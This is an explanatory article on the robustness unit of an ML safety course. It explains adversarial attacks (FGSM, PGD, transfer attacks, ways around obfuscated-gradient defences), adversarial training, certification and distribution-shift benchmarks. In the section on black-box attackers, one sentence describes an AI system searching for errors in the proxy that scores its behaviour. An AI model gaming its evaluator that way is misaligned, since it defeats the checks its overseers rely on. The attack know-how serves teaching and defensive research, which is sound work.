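# The Robustness Unit of the Introduction to ML Safety Course

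## What the unit teaches, and its ideas of risk and long tails

Introduction to ML Safety is a free online course about research that makes machine-learning (ML) systems less dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, designed the course and recorded its lectures. One of its seven units covers robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working acceptably on adversarial, unusual or extreme inputs. The unit has two lectures, "Adversarial Robustness" and "Black Swan Robustness", plus readings, written questions and a coding assignment. It comes after a unit on safety engineering, from which it takes its ideas about risk, and before a unit on monitoring, which is about noticing hazards.

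### The course and its robustness week

The center announced the course in the summer of 2022, after Hendrycks had worked on it for eight months and while students in the ML Safety Scholars programme were trying it out. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* describes the intended audience as ML researchers interested in safety and undergraduates who want to begin safety research. It adds that most earlier teaching material assumed readers were already open to the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which many ML researchers are not. The course therefore keeps to topics with an experimental side. According to *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, applicants to the taught version needed some deep learning, multivariate calculus, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics.

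The course's *Schedule* lists the topics of each lecture. "Adversarial Robustness" begins with optimization pressure, which is how hard a search procedure pushes on a model's weak points, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search procedure of this kind. It then covers attacks that seek any error or a particular one, attackers who can or cannot see inside the model, the transfer of attacks between models, attacks that the defender did not foresee, and attacks on text. It also covers certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input will not alter the prediction. "Black Swan Robustness" covers stress tests, mismatch between training and test data, deliberately difficult shifts in the data, and simulated scenarios.

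Hendrycks spends 31 minutes on adversarial robustness and 23 on black swan robustness in *AI Safety*, an eight-and-a-half-hour recording of the whole course. In *Intro to ML Safety course notes*, Li, Zhang and Gutierrez mark the notes for both robustness lectures as needing revision.

Much of the unit's substance is in the reading. In one eight-week run of the course, students spent the third week on robustness. They watched the two lectures, answered written questions and read two texts. One was the robustness section of "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", an essay by the course's makers on research directions and their bearing on existential risk. The other was "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the paper behind the most widely used defence. The coding assignment, on implementing adversarial robustness methods, was optional because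 students chose two of the course's four assignments. The syllabus added fifteen optional papers on adversarial robustness and eight on long tails and distribution shift. Hendrycks is an author of four of those eight, so the black-swan half of the unit is largely an introduction to his own research.

The center appears to have last advertised a taught run in *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*. The run lasted from June 12 to August 14, probably in 2023, required five to ten hours a week, and paid eligible students $500 on completion. The center has since moved its teaching to a course for a different audience. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) recruited political scientists for a cohort that ran from November 2025 to February 2026.

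That newer course follows a textbook, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), which assumes no background in AI. The book keeps the older course's risk equation and its treatment of long tails but puts both in a chapter on safety engineering. Its section on robustness covers adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong), flawed measures of a goal, and Trojans (hidden functions that an attacker plants in a model). The book has no separate section on the image benchmarks that fill the optional reading for "Black Swan Robustness".

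### Some terms from machine learning

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Given a photograph, for example, it returns a probability for each possible label. Most of the research in the unit concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse predictions. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. This loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

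The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope, over many examples, until the average loss is low. Most attacks in the adversarial lecture start by holding the weights fixed and calculating the slopes for the input pixels instead, which shows how to change the picture to raise the loss.

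Developers fit a model's weights on training data, then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on held-back test data. The standard dataset in image research is ImageNet, whose usual version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Test photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs, so high accuracy is good evidence of how well a model performs on average on similar inputs. It is much weaker evidence of how the model performs on inputs that an attacker picks or that rarely appear in the training data.

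### The risk equation

The safety engineering unit breaks risk into factors, and each of the course's research areas is supposed to lower one of them:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hendrycks explains the terms with a slippery floor. The hazard is the floor itself, and it combines the probability that someone who walks on it will slip with the severity of a fall, which is worse on marble than on carpet. Exposure grows with the number of people who cross the floor and the time it stays wet. Vulnerability depends on the person who falls, for instance on bone density. In the textbook's fuller version the hazard splits into its two parts and the products add up over all hazardous events h:

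risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

An extended version of the equation divides by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover afterwards. Hendrycks uses the equation to show that reducing any factor reduces the risk, and that a factor of zero removes it. He does not present it as rigorous mathematics.

In the course's scheme, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure and alignment lowers the hazard. (The textbook and the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* call alignment "control".) For example, if a driverless car is in a snowstorm, a robust vision system can still read the signs, so the storm does less damage. A monitor detects conditions that the car cannot handle and stops it, so the car spends less time in the storm. Alignment does not affect the snow, because it lowers only the hazards that come from the model itself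 when it pursues the wrong goals.

A participant with a background in oil-industry engineering wrote in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that these pairings were hard to follow. The participant argued that higher vulnerability makes consequences worse, but that it is unclear how a model's ability to cope with new surroundings makes them milder. The participant also argued that exposure should mean coming into contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring "exposes" hazards by revealing hidden ones. Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, commented elsewhere in the review that an anomaly detector could spot situations too dangerous for an AI system and stop people from using the system in them, which seems to answer the objection about monitoring.

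The difficulty with vulnerability is that it depends on who or what is at risk. In the slippery floor example, it is the person who falls. When Hendrycks applies the equation to AI, robustness reduces the AI's vulnerability to attack. If the model is at risk and the snowstorm is the hazard, robustness does reduce vulnerability, as the course claims. But if the public is at risk, the model's mistake is the hazard, and a more robust model makes that hazard less probable without making people less vulnerable to it. Risk falls in both cases, so the equation still supports work on robustness, but it is a poor guide to which factor that work reduces.

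The same participant doubted the line between robustness and alignment, asking why a model whose goals carry over intact from training to use would not count as aligned, and whether goals that were wrong from the start are simply a problem of how to set goals. The two can be separated in some cases. A car with the right destination can misread a sign, which is a failure of robustness alone, and a model can pursue a bad goal consistently in every environment. Other cases are harder to classify. The participant's example is a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still ran to the corner. A change of surroundings caused the failure, as in robustness, but the mouse had learned the wrong goal. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) puts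 errors of this sort under robustness, with the example of a digital assistant that competently books a flight to the wrong city, while the course's reading list puts the mouse paper under monitoring. The categories are more useful for dividing up research than as a theory of how AI systems fail.

### Long tails and black swans

The lecture just before the robustness unit, "Black Swans", covers unknown unknowns, long-tailed distributions, multiplicative processes and "extremistan", the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for domains where single events can outweigh all the rest. In a long-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. Human height has a thin tail, so the tallest tenth of a group has only slightly more than a tenth of the group's total height. Music revenue has a long tail, and according to Hendrycks the most successful 1%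 of artists earn about 77% of the revenue.

The standard mathematical model is the power law. If m is the smallest possible size of an event, the probability that an event exceeds some larger size x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare, so events between 10 and 100 units contribute as much to the expected total as events between 100 and 1,000, and so on upward without end; the mean is infinite. With α = 1.16 the mean exists, and the largest fifth of events account for about 80% of the total. In a bell curve, by contrast, probability falls away so fast that extreme events add almost nothing.

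Long tails often arise where effects multiply. *Long Tails*, a set of lecture slides, introduces the idea with gamblers who each start with $100 and make 20 bets at even odds. In one game, a win adds $50, a loss takes away $40, and the casino extends credit. The average and median gamblers both end with $200, and a gambler who won every bet would have $1,100. In a second game, a win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. The average is then $265, but the median gambler has only $35, and one who won every bet would have more than $332,000. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so over many bets the logarithm of wealth approaches a bell curve, and wealth itself follows a long-tailed curve called the lognormal. If wealth cannot fall below a set minimum, the same kind of process can produce a power law.

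Systems whose parts strongly affect one another can multiply disturbances in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to oddities in the market, each reaction fed the next, and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. Their other main example, stop signs, involves no feedback. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Drivers should ignore some stop signs, such as one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one on an open gate, a shirt or the side of a bus. Each variant is rare, but there are a great many, and a single mistake can kill. In 2021 the same researchers judged that even petabytes of driving data had not made models robust to such cases.

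A black swan is an extreme, high-impact event that lies outside what past experience led people to expect. Hendrycks deliberately uses a loose test, counting an event as a black swan if most people failed to predict it. The 2008 financial crisis qualifies, even though a few specialists saw it coming. The next great Californian earthquake will be a tail event but not a black swan, because everyone expects one eventually. The stop signs are hardly black swans either, since anyone who tried to list strange stop signs could think of many.

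Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, criticize the field for lacking a comprehensive definition of black swans. They argue that black swans, usually attributed to a changing world, can also occur in an unchanging one when people treat a possible event as impossible and misjudge its consequences. Their example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. In their interpretation, the bank's condition stayed the same during that time and only investors' perception of it changed. If they are right, better simulations of a changing world will not uncover every black swan, because some are cases that developers already knew about and had dismissed.

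The participant quoted above could not see much difference between the two robustness lectures, and did not find particularly extreme stressors in "Black Swan Robustness". Some of that is unavoidable, because an event that someone has put into a test is no longer unforeseen. A test can only measure how well a model performs on inputs that were new to the model. Hendrycks accepts this when he recommends stress tests and red teams (people who try to break a system on purpose) as ways to turn some black swans into known unknowns.

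Rare cases might deserve most of the attention, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model makes ordinary errors on 1% of cases and that each causes 1 unit of harm, for an expected harm of 0.01 per case. Suppose also that one case in 10,000 is extreme, that the model fails on half of these, and that each failure causes 10,000 units of harm. The extreme cases then add 0.0001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 0.5 per case, which is about 98% of all expected harm, yet they lower accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points. A developer who halved the ordinary errors would gain half a percentage point of accuracy but prevent only about 1% of the harm. A test might also miss the problem, because a random sample of 10,000 cases has about a 61% chance of containing no extreme failure.

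The result depends heavily on how often extreme cases occur, which nobody can measure well. If they came once in a million instead of once in 10,000, they would cause a third of the expected harm, not 98%. Hendrycks makes a similar point with a lottery that pays $15 almost every time and otherwise costs $10,000. The ticket gains about $5 on average if the chance of the loss is 0.1%, but loses about $15 if the chance is 0.3%. He concludes that precise estimates are out of reach where black swans are possible, and that work on robustness, monitoring and control should not wait for them. The same uncertainty keeps anyone from showing that the tail dominates the expected harm in a particular application, but the arithmetic does show that a high score on an ordinary test cannot rule this out.

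## Adversarial robustness: inputs chosen to cause errors

An input that almost never occurs in ordinary use can become common once someone wants a model to fail. An attacker can take a photograph that the model labels correctly and search for an alteration that causes an error, however unlikely that alteration would be by chance. A defender therefore has to consider the worst input the attacker can produce.

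### The attacker's problem

Call the image x, its correct label y, the model's weights θ and the loss L. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attack budget ε is the largest change allowed, with the size of a change measured by the p-norm ‖δ‖ₚ. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Most research uses the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an L∞ budget can alter every pixel slightly. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an L2 budget can make a few large changes or many small ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ budget for small images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

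The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, wants and may change. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that targeted attacks are harder to carry out and untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. They prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

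Black-box attackers can still use gradients, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses its gradients to find a change that causes an error, and submits the altered image to the target. This works best when the two models' gradients point in similar directions. An AI system could also be the attacker, searching in the same way for errors in a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) that scores its behaviour.

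### Two attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker takes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

A linear model shows why such small changes can do so much. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten categories, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose that a model multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Changing one number by 8/255 moves the total by only about 0.0003. An attacker who picks the sign of every change to match the weights makes them all push the same way:

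3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.02

The chosen change is about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If the total is the log-odds of "cat", a total of 0.5 means a 62% probability. The attack lowers that to about 39%, while the noise barely changes it.

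For a linear model, FGSM finds the best possible change. In a neural network the slopes vary from place to place, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may stop working before the attacker has spent the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the slopes after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and can repeat the search from other starting points. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2, a pixel can reach its limit in four moves from the original image, and later moves can still bring it back if the slope changes sign.

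### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. The unit's main paper on the subject, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, sets it out as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of training images, updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats the process with the new weights on the next batch. The repeated attacks make training slow.

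If the inner search missed the worst changes, the network would learn to resist only weaker ones. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points but reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better, though the experiment cannot rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients do not lead to.

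A wide network trained on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 was 87.3% accurate on unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images after normal training. Transfer attacks did less damage. Under seven-step PGD, the defended network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker had its weights, 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the attacker used a copy trained without the defence.

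Networks trained only against FGSM at this budget learned to handle the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD could also fail if the network was small, leaving it giving the same label to every image.

### Why defences look stronger than they are

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the model. If a defence makes gradients useless, PGD fails to find small changes to the input that still cause errors. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. A processing step may have no usable gradient, random changes to the input may make each gradient unreliable, or a very long calculation may make gradients vanish or explode.

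Attackers can work around each cause of obfuscated gradients. If a defence cleans the image before classifying it, the attacker can run the whole defence as usual but calculate gradients as if the cleaning had left the image unchanged. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradients over many draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues held up under attack, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

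Some warning signs are easy to check: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack with an unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero.

Researchers who test their own defences may still choose poor settings for the attack. To address this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. A third white-box attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth is a black-box search that uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by masking them.

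One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss. If a model multiplies all its class scores by a large constant, its answers stay the same, but the probability of the correct label can come so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The replacement loss divides the gap between the correct class and its closest rival by another gap between scores, so the constant cancels out. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, for all but two, got lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower.

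RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% under attack. That model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The model from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same test, and a normally trained network scores 0%. Robustness has improved a lot, but the best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images in a task with ten categories.

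Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and some leaderboard entries have scored lower under stronger attacks. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% after a stronger test. All these scores are upper limits on robustness, and a better attack could lower them.

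### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing is the main way to certify a model's robustness on large images. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies only to the resulting "smoothed" classifier.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change with an L2 size below the certified radius R can alter the smoothed prediction, where

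R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With only two labels this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a label that wins 84% of the time has a radius of about 0.5, and one that wins 99% of the time has a radius of about 1.16.

The two-label formula can be derived from the case where the boundary between the labels is flat. If that boundary lies at distance R from the image, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(R/σ), so a high winning share implies a distant boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

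On ImageNet, the certified accuracy was 49% against changes with an L2 size below 0.5, which is a small limit. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows a change of about a third of one brightness step per value. Changing every value by 4/255, a common L∞ limit for ImageNet, gives an L2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the certified limit.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the certification procedure samples the noise, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Standard Gaussian noise certifies only an L2 ball, which extends equally far in all directions, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), although researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify other shapes. A slight rotation can change many pixels by far more than the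 radius, in which case the certificate does not cover it. A stable prediction can also be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that the model also labels correctly.

### The cost of robustness and the limits of scale

Papers on adversarial training usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely the accuracy that standard training would have given. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with standard models. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, adversarially trained models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best standard model, and 7.6 points less accurate than a standard model of the same or similar architecture. On ImageNet, these average gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were 5.9 points behind the best standard model.

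The second comparison better measures how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, though about half of Bunzel's matches across the benchmark use a related architecture instead of the same one. The size of the gap can depend heavily on the baseline. The leaderboard's top model is 5.8 points behind the best standard CIFAR-10 model but only 1.1 points behind the normally trained network that RobustBench lists.

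Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a standard model classifies 99.5% of ordinary images correctly and fails on every attacked one. If all errors do equal harm, the top RobustBench model does less harm overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. If each error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

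Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power could close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect artificial images, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The fitted E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model used more than 10²¹, so this is an extrapolation by a factor of up to a billion, and the exact figure deserves little trust.

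Human results independently support the ceiling, however. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best model. Assuming they would have classified the rest of the 10,000 test images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. Using GPT-4's answers as a fourth opinion, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some, the attack had turned the picture into a recognisable example of another category. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The study was very small, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from the test, which counts some reasonable answers as errors.

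### Attackers who do not keep to small changes

A p-norm is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a picture still shows the same thing, even within the usual budget. A more basic objection is that few real attackers have to keep their changes small. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it, or look for an unaltered photograph that the filter already misclassifies. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that anyone who studies a threat model for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of where it applies.

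Small p-norm changes are useful for research because they are easy to define, allow exact comparisons between defences, and usually leave the label intact. They would be a good first step if success against them carried over to other attacks.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2019) proposes testing models against attacks that the defender did not train on, including changes that people can plainly see. It gives the example of advertisers who alter their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes artificial snow, fog and compression errors. The attacker uses gradients to adjust details such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, and light snow adjusted this way causes more errors than heavy random snow.

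In this first version, a score of 100 on an attack meant that a defence did as well as a network trained against that attack. Normal training averaged 14.0 over the six unforeseen attacks, and the best L2 adversarial training averaged 50.7. L∞ training helped at first, but raising the training budget from 8 to 32 brightness steps lowered the unforeseen score from 42.2 to 31.8. The score against L∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, so an L∞ test alone would have made the second model look better.

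In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, again with Hendrycks, released a larger version with eighteen new attacks. Its main score is plain accuracy averaged over eight attacks, so it can't be compared with the earlier version's score. The attacker has full access to the model, and the defender may not train on the test attacks.

| Model | Unaltered images | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight unforeseen attacks |
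|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The three ResNet-50 models share a network design, and among them adversarial training improves the unforeseen score somewhat but lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 20 points. Resistance to L∞ attacks is not necessary for a comparatively good unforeseen score, since ConvNeXt-V2 has none and still scores higher than both adversarially trained ResNets. These models differ in design, size and training data, so the table cannot show which of these made the difference.

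Even an average accuracy of 27.7% is poor, and it overstates how well the model would do against a real attacker, who could choose whichever attack worked best. DINOv2's accuracy against adversarial snow alone is 14.2%. The benchmark also answers only part of the objection by Gilmer and colleagues. It drops the assumption that changes must be tiny and known in advance, but it does not show that anyone has a reason to use attacks like artificial wood grain, another of the eight.

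Larger models and datasets seem to help against visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on noise, geometric masks, artistic renderings and other alterations, without using the models' gradients. The share of successful attacks fell by 3.2 percentage points with ten times as much training data, and by 13.4 points with ten times as many weights. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not separate the effect of model size from that of data. Data quality also seemed to matter, since the best model, a member of the DINOv2 family, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as much data.

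In the same study, Zimmerli and colleagues also found that defensive training on images with geometric masks helped networks cope with new mask shapes but not with new colours. Defences for language models are also incomplete. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger models were not consistently more robust and, when model size stayed fixed, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders.

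## Distribution shift and corruptions: Hendrycks's benchmarks and methods

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. Fog may obscure a scene, a company may buy a cheaper camera, or a model trained on American shops may have to recognise French ones. Each is a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

An attacker picks an adversarial example to suit a particular model. Nobody picks the inputs in a natural shift, which come from changes in place, time, equipment or subject. A corruption is a common degradation, such as blur, noise or fog, and in a benchmark a researcher's program adds it in the same way whatever model is under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. For a model f, an image x and its correct label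 y, they are roughly

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

adversarial robustness = minimum over allowed changes δ of P(f(x + δ) = y)

A model can do well on the average and still score zero on the minimum.

Four of the eight papers on the unit's distribution shift reading list are Hendrycks's. They introduce three image benchmarks, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and a training method called PixMix. Among the other four, ObjectNet is a set of object photographs that controls for biases such as typical backgrounds. *WILDS* collects examples of distribution shift from practical applications, such as satellite images of new regions and molecules with unfamiliar structures. Adversarial NLI tests language understanding, and the last paper argues that image networks rely too much on texture. A participant's notes on the lecture, *Summary of ML Safety Course*,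 mention five benchmarks and four ways of altering training images. Three of the benchmarks and two of the methods are Hendrycks's.

### ImageNet-C and its score

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

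The test applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 versions. In his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), Hendrycks explains that a fixed set of corruptions stops researchers from choosing the ones on which their own method does best, and that a large set is harder to game.

The participant's notes treat the benchmarks as training material. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against that, because a network trained on these corruptions will look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

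Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second measure, relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

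relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Suppose that a model's errors on fog add up to 250 percentage points over the five severities, and AlexNet's add up to 395. (These sums are invented.) The corruption error is 250/395, or 63%. If the clean errors are 24% for the model and 43.5% for AlexNet, subtracting them at each severity removes 120 points from the model's sum and 217.5 from AlexNet's. The ratio rises to 130/177.5, or 73%, because part of the model's apparent gain in robustness came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

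On the benchmark, higher ordinary accuracy accounted for nearly all of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%, so corruptions lowered its accuracy by slightly more points than they lowered AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two.

However, the relative score penalizes accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly and AlexNet 56.5%, so if a corruption made both models misclassify every image, ResNet-50's relative score would be 135%. A score near 100% may therefore understate progress in robustness.

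Other designs improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its relative mCE is 92.8%. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, has a relative mCE of 80.1%.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether predictions stay the same under ten kinds of slight change. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture changes gradually, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. When the object's scale changed gradually, a small ResNet changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. One adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still reduced such changes in prediction by about 41% on a smaller version of the benchmark, which shows that a defence that fails against an attacker can still be useful against ordinary variation.

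### AugMix and PixMix

Networks trained on images with a particular corruption, such as noise or blur, tend to memorise that corruption and fail on others. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) instead varies the training images in many mild ways and keeps the original labels.

AugMix makes three copies of an image and puts each through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels. It blends the three results using random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, then blends the outcome with the original:

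x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·Σ wᵢ·chainᵢ(x)

where m is another random number between 0 and 1. A long chain of operations alone can make a picture unrecognisable, and the blending keeps it close to the original. Training then uses the original and two AugMix versions together:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ·JS(p_original; p_version 1; p_version 2)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the model's three sets of class probabilities are from their average. It is zero if they agree, so the second term penalizes inconsistent predictions, with weight λ. AugMix excludes operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, AugMix lowered the average error of four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5%. Adversarial training lowered it only to 27.2%.

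PixMix mixes training images with patterns from outside the training set. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021, *PixMix*) collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate a particular neuron in a network. The method starts with a training image and, half of the time, alters it with a random operation. It then does zero to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the current image with either another altered copy of the original or one of the collected pictures, by addition or multiplication and with random strength. The label stays the same, so the network must learn to recognize the original object despite the added patterns.

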